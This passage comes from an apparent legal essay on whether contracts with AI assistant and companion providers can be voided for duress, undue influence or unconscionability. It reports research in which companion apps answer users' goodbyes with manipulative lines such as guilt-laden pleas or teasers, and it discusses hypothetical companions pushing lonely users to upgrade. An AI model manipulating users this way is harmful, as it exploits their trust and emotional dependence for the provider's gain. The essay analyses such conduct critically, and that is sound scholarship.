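In the last row, paying is a gain, so its cost is negative. The pressure is 20 in every row because it depends only on how her two choices compare with each other. A judge must therefore decide what the provider owed her before using the burden to decide whether the provider coerced her.

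### How easily users can leave

Four in five American adults who use AI assistants have tried a second one, but only about 43% rely on different assistants for different tasks, according to *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Gemini, Google's assistant, for 25%. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 users recruited through an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population of users.

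*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller survey, of 237 people, in which only 17.6% used a single platform, and infers that switching costs are low. That inference is shaky, because the respondents knew more about technology than most people, and someone who uses two assistants may still be unable to do without one of them. Both surveys came before Muse and Dots, so neither measured how hard it is to leave an agent that has run someone's calendar and correspondence for a year.

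For such a user, the main obstacle to leaving may be losing the information the system has stored about her. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that people who let an AI system keep track of their commitments and preferences gradually stop doing it themselves and become increasingly dependent on the system's memory, while the system does not depend on theirs. Someone who leaves then has to start again with a system that has no record of her. Dorri and Zwick predict that this will help leading companies keep their customers, and that a right to transfer the history would weaken the effect. Their paper is theoretical and contains no data.

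One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for his hobbies because teaching another model about himself would take too much effort. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds," he explained. Few judges would release him from a contract on that ground, since he could tell another model the same thing. The translator has a better argument, because her assistant holds two years of clients' preferred terms and she may not remember them all.

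Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to make leaving a provider much easier. People often stay with a bank or a payroll service because moving means the tedious work of transferring old records, updating regular payments, and checking that everything still works. An agent can do this work because each task has a clear test of success. It can also run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the cost of switching will fall towards zero, except where the user cannot export her history or other people refuse to move with her.

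The first exception covers much of what an AI provider holds. The second matters less, since the translator's clients do not need to join her new assistant. The old provider might also block the agent collecting her records. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to restrict such agents, and think the outcome will depend partly on whether the law treats the agent as the user.

Once a user has her history, giving it to another model can be cheap. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports an experiment that sent identical histories of up to 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to two companies' models. One company had already processed the history and cached the results, so it charged less to read the same text again. Without that discount, the second company was between 44% and 47% cheaper, so the only price penalty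 for leaving was the loss of the cache. But the researchers had the whole history, while the translator cannot download the notes she would need to send to a rival.

According to *PromptPET* (2026), recent AI systems increasingly let users export their memory and import it elsewhere. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) is more cautious, warning that the combined effort of downloading data and cost of running a model over it may be more than most users will accept, but it treats these as engineering problems that developers are already solving. Providers can use the same advances to keep their customers. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, observes that AI makes it cheaper for firms to write their own software, while vendors use it to raise switching costs through personalisation and closer integration with their customers'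 work.

A court needs to know what the particular user could have done on the day of the demand, not which trend will win. An export button that worked in June was not an alternative in July if the provider had removed it by then. An export tool that is hard to use might be a reasonable alternative for a company with its own technical staff, but not for a disabled man whose agent orders his medicines.

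### Why an equally good model may not be enough

Some users could turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot take it away from people who already have a copy. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared these models with the best paid ones on a capability index. For each open model, he found the date when a publicly available paid model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

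By this measure, a user who lost access to every paid model could still have roughly what the best of them offered at the start of September. She might need a hosting company to run the replacement model, but she could choose among several and switch again if one raised its price. If a provider threatens to withdraw only its model's general ability, then, most users can replace what they would lose.

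Raschka's index compares models, so it does not measure what a particular user would lose by switching. If the translator moved to Kimi, the new system might translate as well as her old one but have no information about her clients, such as which term one of them rejected last spring. A higher score on the index would not supply that information. On the figures used earlier, a rival is worth $55 a month to her with the notes and $30 without them.

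*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes a similar point about businesses. Even when an open model can do the same work, a customer's chat history is hard to transfer, and the customer must rebuild its tools and set their permissions again. The paper cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year, and treats customers' failure to switch as a sign that they are paying for something else. Some of that may be reliability, which people can prefer without being trapped. The paper also predicts that customers will switch when the price difference is large enough.

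This suggests that courts should ask whether the user could replace the particular thing the provider threatened to take away. Someone who mainly wants help with emails almost always has a reasonable alternative. Cursor's developers had one too, because they could connect their own OpenAI accounts. The difficult cases involve records the user cannot copy, work an agent has half finished, or a deadline that leaves no time to switch providers. Someone who uses an AI companion may feel that no other system could replace it, but the doctrine of undue influence is better suited to that attachment.

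### Terms that block something the user already has

A provider can sometimes remove the alternatives itself by locking a user out until she accepts new terms. Kim (2014), in *Situational Duress and the Aberrance of Electronic Contracts*, proposed extending duress to such cases. Her "situational duress" has three conditions:

- A company uses an electronic contract to block a consumer's access to a product or service.
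- The consumer has a "vested interest" in that product or service.
- She accepts the terms because the company blocked her after she tried to reject them.

Kim would treat the resulting contract as void, not merely voidable.

Suppose a woman buys a television for $600. A year later, it displays new terms, including a clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. She presses the back button and tries to change the channel, but the television does nothing until she presses "agree". All three conditions seem to hold. Her neighbour, who has the same television, pressed "agree" at once, so he fails the third condition. That seems harsh when the screen offered him no way to refuse, but her attempts are evidence that the block made her accept.

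If a manufacturer disables a woman's television to make her agree to its terms, she might not need a new doctrine, because she owns the television and disabling it to obtain her agreement resembles duress of goods. The manufacturer could reply that she had alternatives. Buying another television is a poor one, because she would be paying twice for something she already had. Pressing "agree" and then opting out of arbitration by letter within thirty days would be a much better one, provided the terms allowed it and the screen told her about it.

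Feldman (2015), in *Pre-Dispute Arbitration Agreements, Freedom Of Contract, And The Economic Duress Defense*, criticised Kim's proposal and two others that would use duress to help consumers escape arbitration clauses. Feldman, a lawyer with the US Army Corps of Engineers, accepted that such clauses can be unfair, but he thought all three proposals drew unworkable distinctions between coercion and legitimate bargaining and would make consumer contracts less predictable. He also argued that the Federal Arbitration Act would override these new versions of duress if consumers used them against arbitration clauses.

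Feldman's main objection is weak for the television, because disabling a product someone has bought is clearly different from refusing to sell her a new one. The objection is stronger for subscriptions, because it is harder to say when a subscriber has a vested interest. The translator probably has one in a year of service that she has already paid for, but probably not in next month's service if she pays by the month. Her notes fall somewhere in between. A judge would have to work out what the provider owed her, as with a baseline of rights.

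Feldman also objected that Kim would make the contract void, although the usual rule makes it voidable. The usual rule seems better for consumers. New terms might include a longer guarantee as well as the arbitration clause. The owner of the television can decide whether the guarantee is worth keeping if the contract is voidable, but if it is void, the manufacturer too can say that the guarantee never had any effect.

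An AI provider could avoid most of this dispute by giving users who decline new terms enough time to sign in and download their records. They would lose the service but keep their records, so a court could much more easily find that they had a choice.

### Whether the pressure caused the agreement

A user with no reasonable alternative may still have agreed for a reason other than the pressure. In *Barton v Armstrong*, the businessman who received death threats also had commercial reasons for buying out his colleague. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that he had not proved that the threats made him sign. The Privy Council disagreed by three votes to two, holding that it was enough for the threats to be *a* reason for signing, even if he might well have signed without them.

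The majority took this rule from the law on false statements, where a seller who lies cannot keep the deal by showing that the buyer might have bought anyway. They also required Armstrong to prove that his threats had contributed nothing to Barton's decision. The two dissenting judges largely accepted the law but thought that, on the evidence, the threats had not influenced Barton.

English courts are stricter about economic pressure. In *Huyton v Peter Cremer* (1999), the judge thought the victim should at least have to show that she would not have agreed *but for* the illegitimate pressure. The difference is defensible. A death threat has no proper place in a negotiation, so undoing any deal influenced by one does little harm. But some economic pressure influences almost every deal, and a rule as generous as Barton's would put many ordinary settlements in doubt.

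American courts apply a subjective test, which looks at the effect on the actual victim. *Duress by Threat* explains that it does not matter if she was unusually timid. A user who panics at a countdown clock could therefore prove causation even if most people would have ignored it. But the defendant's actions must also have caused the duress, as the court required in *Interpharm v Wells Fargo* (2011), which Kiener and Patterson cite. If the translator's only difficulty is a deadline that her own client set, her provider did not cause it.

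The difference between "a reason" and "but for" could decide the translator's case. Suppose her provider is allowed to raise the price but not to threaten to delete her notes. If the price is $50 a month, she would have left if she could have taken the notes, so the threat is a but-for cause of her agreement. If the price is $40, she gains $40 by staying and would gain only $35 by leaving with the notes, so she would have stayed without the threat. The threat may still have been one of her reasons for agreeing, which would be enough under Barton's rule but not under the but-for test.

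On these figures, the threat changes her decision only if the new price is between $45 and $70. Below $45 she would stay even if she could take her notes, and above $70 she would leave even without them. In practice, nobody, including the translator, knows such values to within five dollars. Judges have to infer what she would have done from her behavior, such as whether she protested or had started looking for a rival.

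### What a provider's records can prove

An AI provider's logs may reveal a great deal about that behaviour, such as when the translator opened the warning, whether she tried to export her notes, and what she asked the assistant about other services. If she tried the export button twice and paid a minute after it failed, she has good evidence that the threat worked. The logs could also help the provider. If she wrote in March that she would happily pay $60, the provider could use that message to argue that she renewed because she wanted the product.

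The provider is better placed to use this evidence because it keeps the archive. Dorri and Zwick describe a user who contests a decision, such as a change to her subscription, and has no record comparable to the old conversations the provider cites as proof. They also warn that a company can choose which parts of the history to present. A court can order the provider to hand over the rest, but the translator's lawyer has to know what to ask for, and few people would sue over $30 a month.

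Providers also run split tests, in which they show different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. Suppose a provider sends 10,000 users a renewal notice that threatens deletion and another 10,000 the same notice without the threat. If 30% of the first group renew and only 20% of the second, this is strong evidence that the threat increased renewals, because the groups were chosen at random.

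It says much less about any one user. If the threat drove nobody away, then of every 30 people who renewed after seeing it, 20 would have renewed anyway and 10 renewed because of it. The chance that the threat was a but-for cause of one such person's renewal is

(30 − 20) ÷ 30 = 1/3.

In a civil case, a claimant must normally show that her account is more likely true than not, so one third is too low. The split test alone would be enough only if the threat had more than doubled the rate of renewal.

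The true figure could be higher, because threats also annoy some users into leaving. Suppose that 5 in every 100 users would have renewed after the plain notice but left when they saw the threat. Then only 15 of the 30 would have renewed either way, and the other 15 renewed because of the threat. The chance rises to a half, although the provider's results are the same. One third is therefore a minimum for the group as a whole, and a split test cannot show how much higher the true figure is.

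The translator can combine the test with her own history. Among users who tried to export their notes and then looked at a rival's prices, the threat probably persuaded far more than a third of those who renewed. The provider could check this by comparing similar users in the two groups, and a court could ask it to. The result would be uncertain if few users were similar, and an expert who tried enough subgroups might find one that supported either side.

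The provider may not have run any test, or may have deleted the results. In such cases it would be fairer to follow *Barton* and require whoever applied the illegitimate pressure to prove that it made no difference, because the provider holds most of the evidence and can run experiments that users cannot. But English courts normally put the burden of proof on the person claiming economic duress, so the translator would be wise to photograph the warning before she pays.

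## Undue influence: trust and dependence used against the user

An AI companion can sell a lonely man a more expensive plan without threatening him. Suppose he pays $15 a month, and the companion tells him at midnight how much closer the two of them could be for $40. He would struggle to claim duress, because refusing would leave everything as it was. Undue influence fits his complaint better, since it is based on trust or dependence and doesn't require a threat.

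Undue influence comes from the courts of equity, which were once separate from the English common-law courts and softened some of their rules. When duress covered little more than violence, the courts of equity also released people from transactions obtained by abusing their trust. The leading modern decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). It dealt with eight appeals in which wives had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business or personal debts, and later said their husbands had unduly influenced them.

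### Actual and presumed influence

Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, described two kinds of unacceptable conduct. The first is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and it now overlaps heavily with duress. In the second, one person gains influence over another through a relationship and takes unfair advantage of it. This may happen without visible persuasion, because someone who trusts an adviser to look after her affairs may agree to whatever he proposes.

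The terms *actual* and *presumed* undue influence mostly describe two ways of proving a case. Undue influence is actual when the claimant proves the pressure or abuse directly, and presumed when she proves a relationship and a suspicious transaction from which the court infers the abuse. A claimant who cannot use the presumption may still win on direct evidence.

AI users may have unusually good direct evidence of undue influence. A widow whose nephew talked her out of her savings has only her memory of the conversation, and he will probably remember it differently. The lonely man has a transcript, if the company kept it, and a judge can read exactly what appeared on his screen before he paid.

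### How the presumption works

In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and given the mother superior about £7,000. The rules required members to treat the superior's voice as the voice of God and not to seek outside advice without her permission. The superior had not pressed Miss Allcard for the money and had used it for the sisterhood's charitable work. The Court of Appeal still thought Miss Allcard could have recovered what remained when she left. But she waited about six years to sue, and two of the three judges held that this was too long.

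A claimant today must first show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. She need not show this in some relationships, where the law assumes the influence and allows no evidence against it. The House of Lords gave as examples parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Husband and wife are not on the list, because a wife may give her husband a great deal out of ordinary affection. A bank's customer must prove the trust and usually cannot, though an exceptional one might.

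The transaction must also call for an explanation. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Lindley distinguished small gifts from those too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls defended this requirement in *Etridge*, reasoning that without it courts would have to suspect undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present or a client agreed to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees.

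If a claimant proves that they trusted the other party and that the transaction is puzzling, the other party must produce evidence to rebut a presumption of undue influence. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father short of money had persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his debts. The children had no direct evidence of pressure, but they won because he did not come to court to explain himself. A judge must still decide, on all the evidence, whether someone abused their influence. The presumption only determines who loses if nobody explains the transaction, and the more the transaction harms the vulnerable party, the better the explanation must be.

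Some American courts require more of the stronger party. According to the Illinois Courts' *Undue Influence*, a model jury instruction, a party seeking to enforce a contract made in a fiduciary relationship must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the contract was fair, that no undue influence produced it, and that the other party had independent advice. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a trustee.

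### When advice is enough

Independent advice is the usual way to rebut the presumption, but the advice must be good. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1928), a lawyer checked that an elderly woman understood a deed of gift and was signing it freely. He did not discover that she was giving away almost everything she owned, or tell her that she could achieve much the same result by will. The Privy Council set the gift aside. It added that the recipient could also rebut the presumption by proving in some other way that the donor had exercised an independent will.

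A person can know exactly what a document does and still sign it because someone else wants her to. In *Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004), the Court of Appeal set aside a man's gift of his house to his sister even though he had seen his own solicitor first. It held that the advice must actually free the donor from the influence.

The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) is the closest case to a software confirmation screen. Mr Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, depended on a neighbour, Mrs Osborn, for shopping and meals. From his hospital bed, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. They came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and cashing them in exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000. Mrs Osborn asked whether he was sure but never told him the total, what he would have left, or that he might owe tax. The trial judge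 accepted that he had meant to give her the money, but the Court of Appeal set the gift aside because he had not given it full and informed thought.

An "Are you sure?" button does no more than Mrs Osborn did. A provider would have a much stronger defence if it had shown the user what he had spent that year, whether he used what he already paid for, and what a cheaper plan would lack. Letting him cancel for a full refund the next morning would also help. Few people will hire a lawyer to discuss a $40 subscription, so information and time are the realistic substitutes for legal advice. An explanation written by the companion would carry less weight, because the companion is the source of the influence.

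### The American definition

Section 177 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with him justifies her in assuming that he "will not act in a manner inconsistent with" her welfare. The contract is then voidable.

Lexplug's summary of *Russo v. Miller* (1989) describes how Maine's highest court adopted this definition. Sandra Russo had recently left a psychiatric hospital when a neighbour who knew of her illness persuaded her to sell most of her land to two investors. She signed on the day she met them, for $25,000, without a lawyer or a valuer. The investors later bought a neighbouring piece of her former land for $20,000 and sold two acres of it for $84,000. The court set the sale aside after considering the low price, the lack of advice and Russo's illness together.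 It counted the neighbours' persuasion against the investors, who had paid the neighbours a finder's fee.

Some American courts also apply the doctrine of undue influence to high-pressure persuasion between people with no relationship of trust. In June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a Californian schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He alleged that his principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment when he had gone forty hours without sleep. He said they told him that they wanted to help, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise his arrest unless he resigned at once. He resigned, and the following month a court dismissed the charges.

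In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal rejected a teacher's claim that he had resigned under duress, because the district had a right and a duty to begin dismissal proceedings. But it let him pursue a claim of undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The court listed common signs of such persuasion, including an odd time or place, an insistence on finishing at once, dire warnings about delay, several persuaders against one person, the absence of an adviser, and a claim that there is no time to find one.

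The midnight upgrade shows some of these signs. The hour is late and the man is alone, and a countdown on the price would add two more. But the school officials came to Odorizzi's home, while the lonely man opened the app himself, as he does most nights. The court also warned that undue influence does not let people escape ordinary bad bargains, such as when a woman buys a dress because the saleswoman used all her wiles, then learns from a friend that it is unfashionable.

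### Coercion and manipulation

Coercion relies on the victim's reasoning. When a provider threatens to delete the translator's notes unless she pays, she correctly concludes that refusing has become worse. Manipulation bypasses reasoning by leading someone to a choice without giving her a better reason to make it, for example by approaching her when she is tired or making her feel guilty.

A coercive threat lowers *r*, the value of refusing, below the baseline *b*, but a manipulator can leave every value unchanged. Suppose that, on a calm morning, the lonely man would value the features of the $40 plan at $5 a month more than those of his $15 plan. The upgrade costs another $25 a month, so accepting leaves him $20 a month worse off, while refusing leaves him where he was. The upgrade is therefore a poor deal that he was free to ignore, rather than an offer or a threat. His accepting it is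 some evidence of manipulation, though people also make bad purchases without being manipulated.

Lies fall somewhere between the two. The translator who is falsely warned that files will vanish tonight still reasons about what to do, but from a false premise. Emotional appeals are also hard to classify. A friend who says she will miss you gives you a true and relevant reason to stay, but an AI companion that says it needs its user gives him a false reason if it has no needs.

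A finding of undue influence does not depend on whether the person was threatened or tricked. The doctrine covers the threat of prosecution in *Williams v Bayley*, where the father understood his position, and it covers Miss Allcard, who was perhaps neither threatened nor tricked. That breadth is useful when an AI system mixes good advice, affection and salesmanship in one conversation, but it also makes undue influence harder to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. The UNC School of Government's *Contracts* (2003), a North Carolina jury instruction, states that fair argument and persuasion are not undue influence, and leaves jurors to decide what is fair from the parties' condition and relationship.

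### Companion apps' replies to a farewell

The best evidence that companion apps use such techniques concerns their replies when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 1,200 of these replies, 200 from each of six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply.

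In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleas not to abandon the companion and descriptions of physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

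The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral one or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

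| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
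| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint was the most effective reply, and it worked by making people curious. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people in any group stayed, although anger led some to write back. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening.

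People rated every manipulative reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but the hint did not make them more likely to plan to leave the app. A company therefore cannot rely on customer losses as a warning about its most effective tactic, and a court cannot treat the absence of complaints as proof that users decided freely.

These results support a claim of actual influence better than a presumption based on trust. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It worked on strangers, so it does not seem to depend on a relationship. The participants gave up only a minute or two, and nobody bought anything. A message that keeps someone talking for 80 seconds might not persuade them to pay another $25 a month, although a company could easily offer the upgrade in the message that follows "one more thing".

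### Attachment that users pay to keep

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied longer attachments. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, selected those that seemed to come from teenagers writing about reliance on chatbots, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They paraphrase the quotations in the paper to protect the writers.

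One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing the companion felt unbearable. Another considered spending money they could not really afford to see how a new companion would develop without restrictions. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it was not real. A fourth thought they could rebuild their character on another service, but that it would not be the same companion.

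A language model inferred the writers' ages from their posts, and the search targeted attachment and distress, so the study cannot show how common such experiences are. It does show that attachment can keep users subscribed without any sales pitch. Actual teenagers often have a simpler remedy, because English and American law let minors escape many contracts.

The study also discusses OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, which one user called an unwanted breakup. OpenAI brought the model back only for paying users, so someone who had grown attached to it on the free tier had to subscribe to use it again.

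That sequence would make a weak case of undue influence, although it looks bad. OpenAI restored the model because users demanded it, and the study does not suggest that GPT-4o had urged anyone to subscribe. The obvious explanation for a subscription at the usual price is also that the user liked the model and wanted to use it. The case would be stronger if a provider removed a model to find out who would pay for its return, or if the model itself told free users that they could save it by upgrading.

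### Whether an assistant or companion can raise the presumption

No court has put AI systems among the relationships in which the law assumes influence, so a user would have to prove trust or ascendancy, which some could. The translator lets her assistant read her mail and plan her work, and Lord Nicholls described the typical case as one person trusting another to look after her affairs. The lonely man relies on his companion for comfort more than for advice, but the House of Lords also mentioned dependence and vulnerability. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that a companion may gain influence over its user's behaviour by adapting to his personality and tastes.

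Suppose the translator asks her assistant which plan she needs. It recommends the $200 plan, and she takes it, although she has never used more than the $20 plan allows. She would pay an extra $2,160 a year for nothing. This transaction calls for an explanation, and the provider is the party that can give one, because it knows how much she used and why the assistant recommended the plan. The presumption would make her claim easier than one for duress, where she must normally prove causation from records the provider controls.

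Marks (2026) would go further and impose fiduciary duties on some companies that deploy AI, as *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* explains. More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but the law never adopted the idea. Marks thinks it failed because users did not delegate any defined task to a platform or trust it in the way fiduciary law requires. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites that kind of delegation and trust.

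On this view, whether a company owes users fiduciary duties depends on how it markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. The company would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system took on. Loyalty would rule out taking kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance, and the company could not use its standard terms to avoid these duties. Marks argues that courts can already recognize such duties, because they have long identified new fiduciary relationships from the facts.

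Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also proposes that fiduciary principles guide the design of conversational agents. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that build or deploy consumer agents, especially in fields such as finance and health care.

Marks's approach fits the translator's assistant better than the companion. An assistant that chooses a plan for her does an adviser's job. Companionship alone does not make a friend a fiduciary, though a user may credit a companion with an authority it never claimed. Marks allows for this by placing systems on a spectrum, from those sold for roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill to those on which users merely project authority. Many companions probably fall in between.

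A user's knowledge that she is dealing with a seller does not rule out undue influence. Clients know that solicitors charge fees, and the law still assumes that solicitors influence them. Undue influence depends more on whether the user could reasonably expect loyalty on the matter in hand. In *Odorizzi*, the California Court of Appeal found no confidential relationship between the teacher and his employer, partly because each side negotiating the end of a job expects the other to act in its own interest. The translator should likewise expect a price-rise notice to serve the provider's interests. She has much better reason to trust the assistant's answer to "Which plan do I need?", unless the assistant makes clear that it is selling.

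The size of most purchases is a more serious obstacle. A $25 increase looks like the everyday spending that Lindley and Nicholls wanted to leave alone. Repeated purchases could change this. If the lonely man bought his companion 200 virtual gifts at $25 each in a year, he would spend $5,000 on an income of $24,000, which would be hard to explain by ordinary motives. A judge might examine each gift separately because each was a separate decision, whereas the several payments from Mr Pritler's account carried out a single decision. Looking at the total would be more realistic, since a steady influence can produce many small payments as easily as one large one.

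It is also doubtful whether the doctrine applies to software. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) observe that courts have generally applied it to influence between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. An AI companion may therefore have no interests of its own to put ahead of the user's, but its provider does have interests and receives the money.

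English law does not require a wicked motive for undue influence. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Cotton explained that courts intervene for reasons of public policy, not because the recipient has done wrong. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, which reports the case of the man who gave his sister his house, records that the sister stressed nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. The Court of Appeal still dismissed her appeal. A provider would gain little by proving that its companion meant no harm. It could argue more plausibly that the user trusted the companion, not the provider. The outcome would then depend on whether the law treats the companion's influence as the provider's own.

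### The European rule on aggressive selling

EU consumer law uses "undue influence" in a different sense, which does not require a relationship of trust. Article 2(j) of Directive 2005/29, on unfair commercial practices, defines it as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening physical force. The pressure must significantly limit the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

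Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to. It must also lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, or be likely to. Article 9 lists what authorities should consider:

- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the practice;
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour;
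- the exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance that the trader knows about and that is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement;
- burdensome obstacles to using contractual rights, including the right to leave or switch;
- threats to do something that the trader cannot legally do.

Several of these could apply to a companion. A system that has been told its user's wife died last week and recommends an upgrade that evening may be exploiting a misfortune. A provider that makes users click through a series of pleading messages before they can cancel may be creating an obstacle to leaving. But the influence has to involve pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered telephone contracts that customers had to sign while a courier waited at the door. It held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for instance, the courier warned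 that delaying would mean worse terms. A companion that merely hints that it has one more thing to say might not apply enough pressure to meet this test.

The European test makes experiments much more useful as evidence. An authority that wants to stop a practice only has to show its likely effect on the average consumer, or on the average member of a vulnerable group the trader could foresee affecting. A split test can help show this, even though it may not prove what moved a particular user. Lonely users of an app sold as a cure for loneliness could well be such a vulnerable group.

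Stopping an unfair practice does not automatically cancel the contracts it produced. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive mostly leaves their validity to national law, although since 2022 member states have had to give consumers harmed by such practices access to remedies, which can include ending the contract. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (Faraoni, 2026) raises the same problem about the EU's AI Act. Article 5 of the act prohibits some manipulative uses of AI, but it does not apply in the United Kingdom, and people will be manipulated into contracts whether or not a law forbids it. Faraoni compares manipulation by AI with manipulation by humans to work out how contract law should treat those agreements.

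Britain kept rules against aggressive selling after leaving the EU, so the lonely man would not have to rely on equity alone. Those rules could help him most if his AI companion had pressed him to buy on a bad night. If it had been kind to him for two years and then mentioned the $40 plan, he would have to show that he trusted it and that his spending needed an explanation. He would probably fail if he had bought only one upgrade.

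## Unconscionable bargains: fair process, fair terms and exploited weakness

A user can be bound by terms that look indefensible even if she never trusted her provider and it never threatened her. In the United States, Canada and Australia, she can ask a court not to enforce those terms because they are unconscionable. Lord Hodge used "unconscionable" in *Times Travel* to describe how bad a lawful threat must be to count as duress, but in these three countries it also names a separate doctrine that requires no threat. Their courts disagree about how serious the user's weakness must be and whether the stronger party must have known about it.

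### The American test

Under section 208 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a court may refuse to enforce a contract that was unconscionable when the parties made it, enforce the contract without the offending term, or limit how that term applies. The section does not define unconscionability, so American courts usually start from *Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a federal appeals court decision from Washington, D.C.

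Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on credit from a furniture shop that knew she was raising seven children on $218 a month from the government. The contract spread each payment across everything she had not finished paying for. If a customer owed $10 on a rug and $90 on a stereo and paid $10, only $1 went towards the rug. The customer would still owe something on the rug until the stereo was paid off too, and the shop could take back both after a missed payment. Williams defaulted after buying a stereo for $515, when she had paid about $1,400 of the $1,800 total. The shop tried to repossess everything she had bought since 1957.

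The trial judge thought he had no power to help her, but the appeals court held that he did and sent the case back. It described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. Lawyers call these two parts procedural and substantive unconscionability, and courts normally require some of each. They will usually enforce a harsh term that both sides negotiated, or a reasonable term that nobody read.

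Judges are more willing to strike out a clause than a price. A New York judge did reduce the price in *Jones v Star Credit* (1969), where a couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900 plus credit charges for a freezer worth at most $300. He let them keep it for the $600 or so they had already paid. Few price cases are that extreme. The translator would find it hard to argue that $50 a month is unconscionable when the assistant is worth $80 to her.

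### A ticket seller with no rival

In *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the American test to a website that controls access to something people want. Ticketmaster, part of the same group as the concert promoter Live Nation, sells most tickets for large American venues. Some buyers sued both companies for anticompetitive practices, and the companies replied that the buyers had agreed to take every dispute to a private arbitrator.

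Ticketmaster had added the terms in July 2021, while defending a similar lawsuit. The terms sent disputes to New Era, a new arbitration company that had just signed up Live Nation and Ticketmaster as its first subscribers. The court found the process extremely unfair. Fans had to accept the terms or give up buying from the main seller. Ticketmaster could change the terms without notice, and anyone who kept using the site accepted the changes, even for disputes about earlier purchases. Someone who bought a digital ticket in May might have to open the site in August to use it, and would then be accepting new rules about the May purchase. New Era's rules were so confused that Live Nation's lawyer struggled to explain them to the judges.

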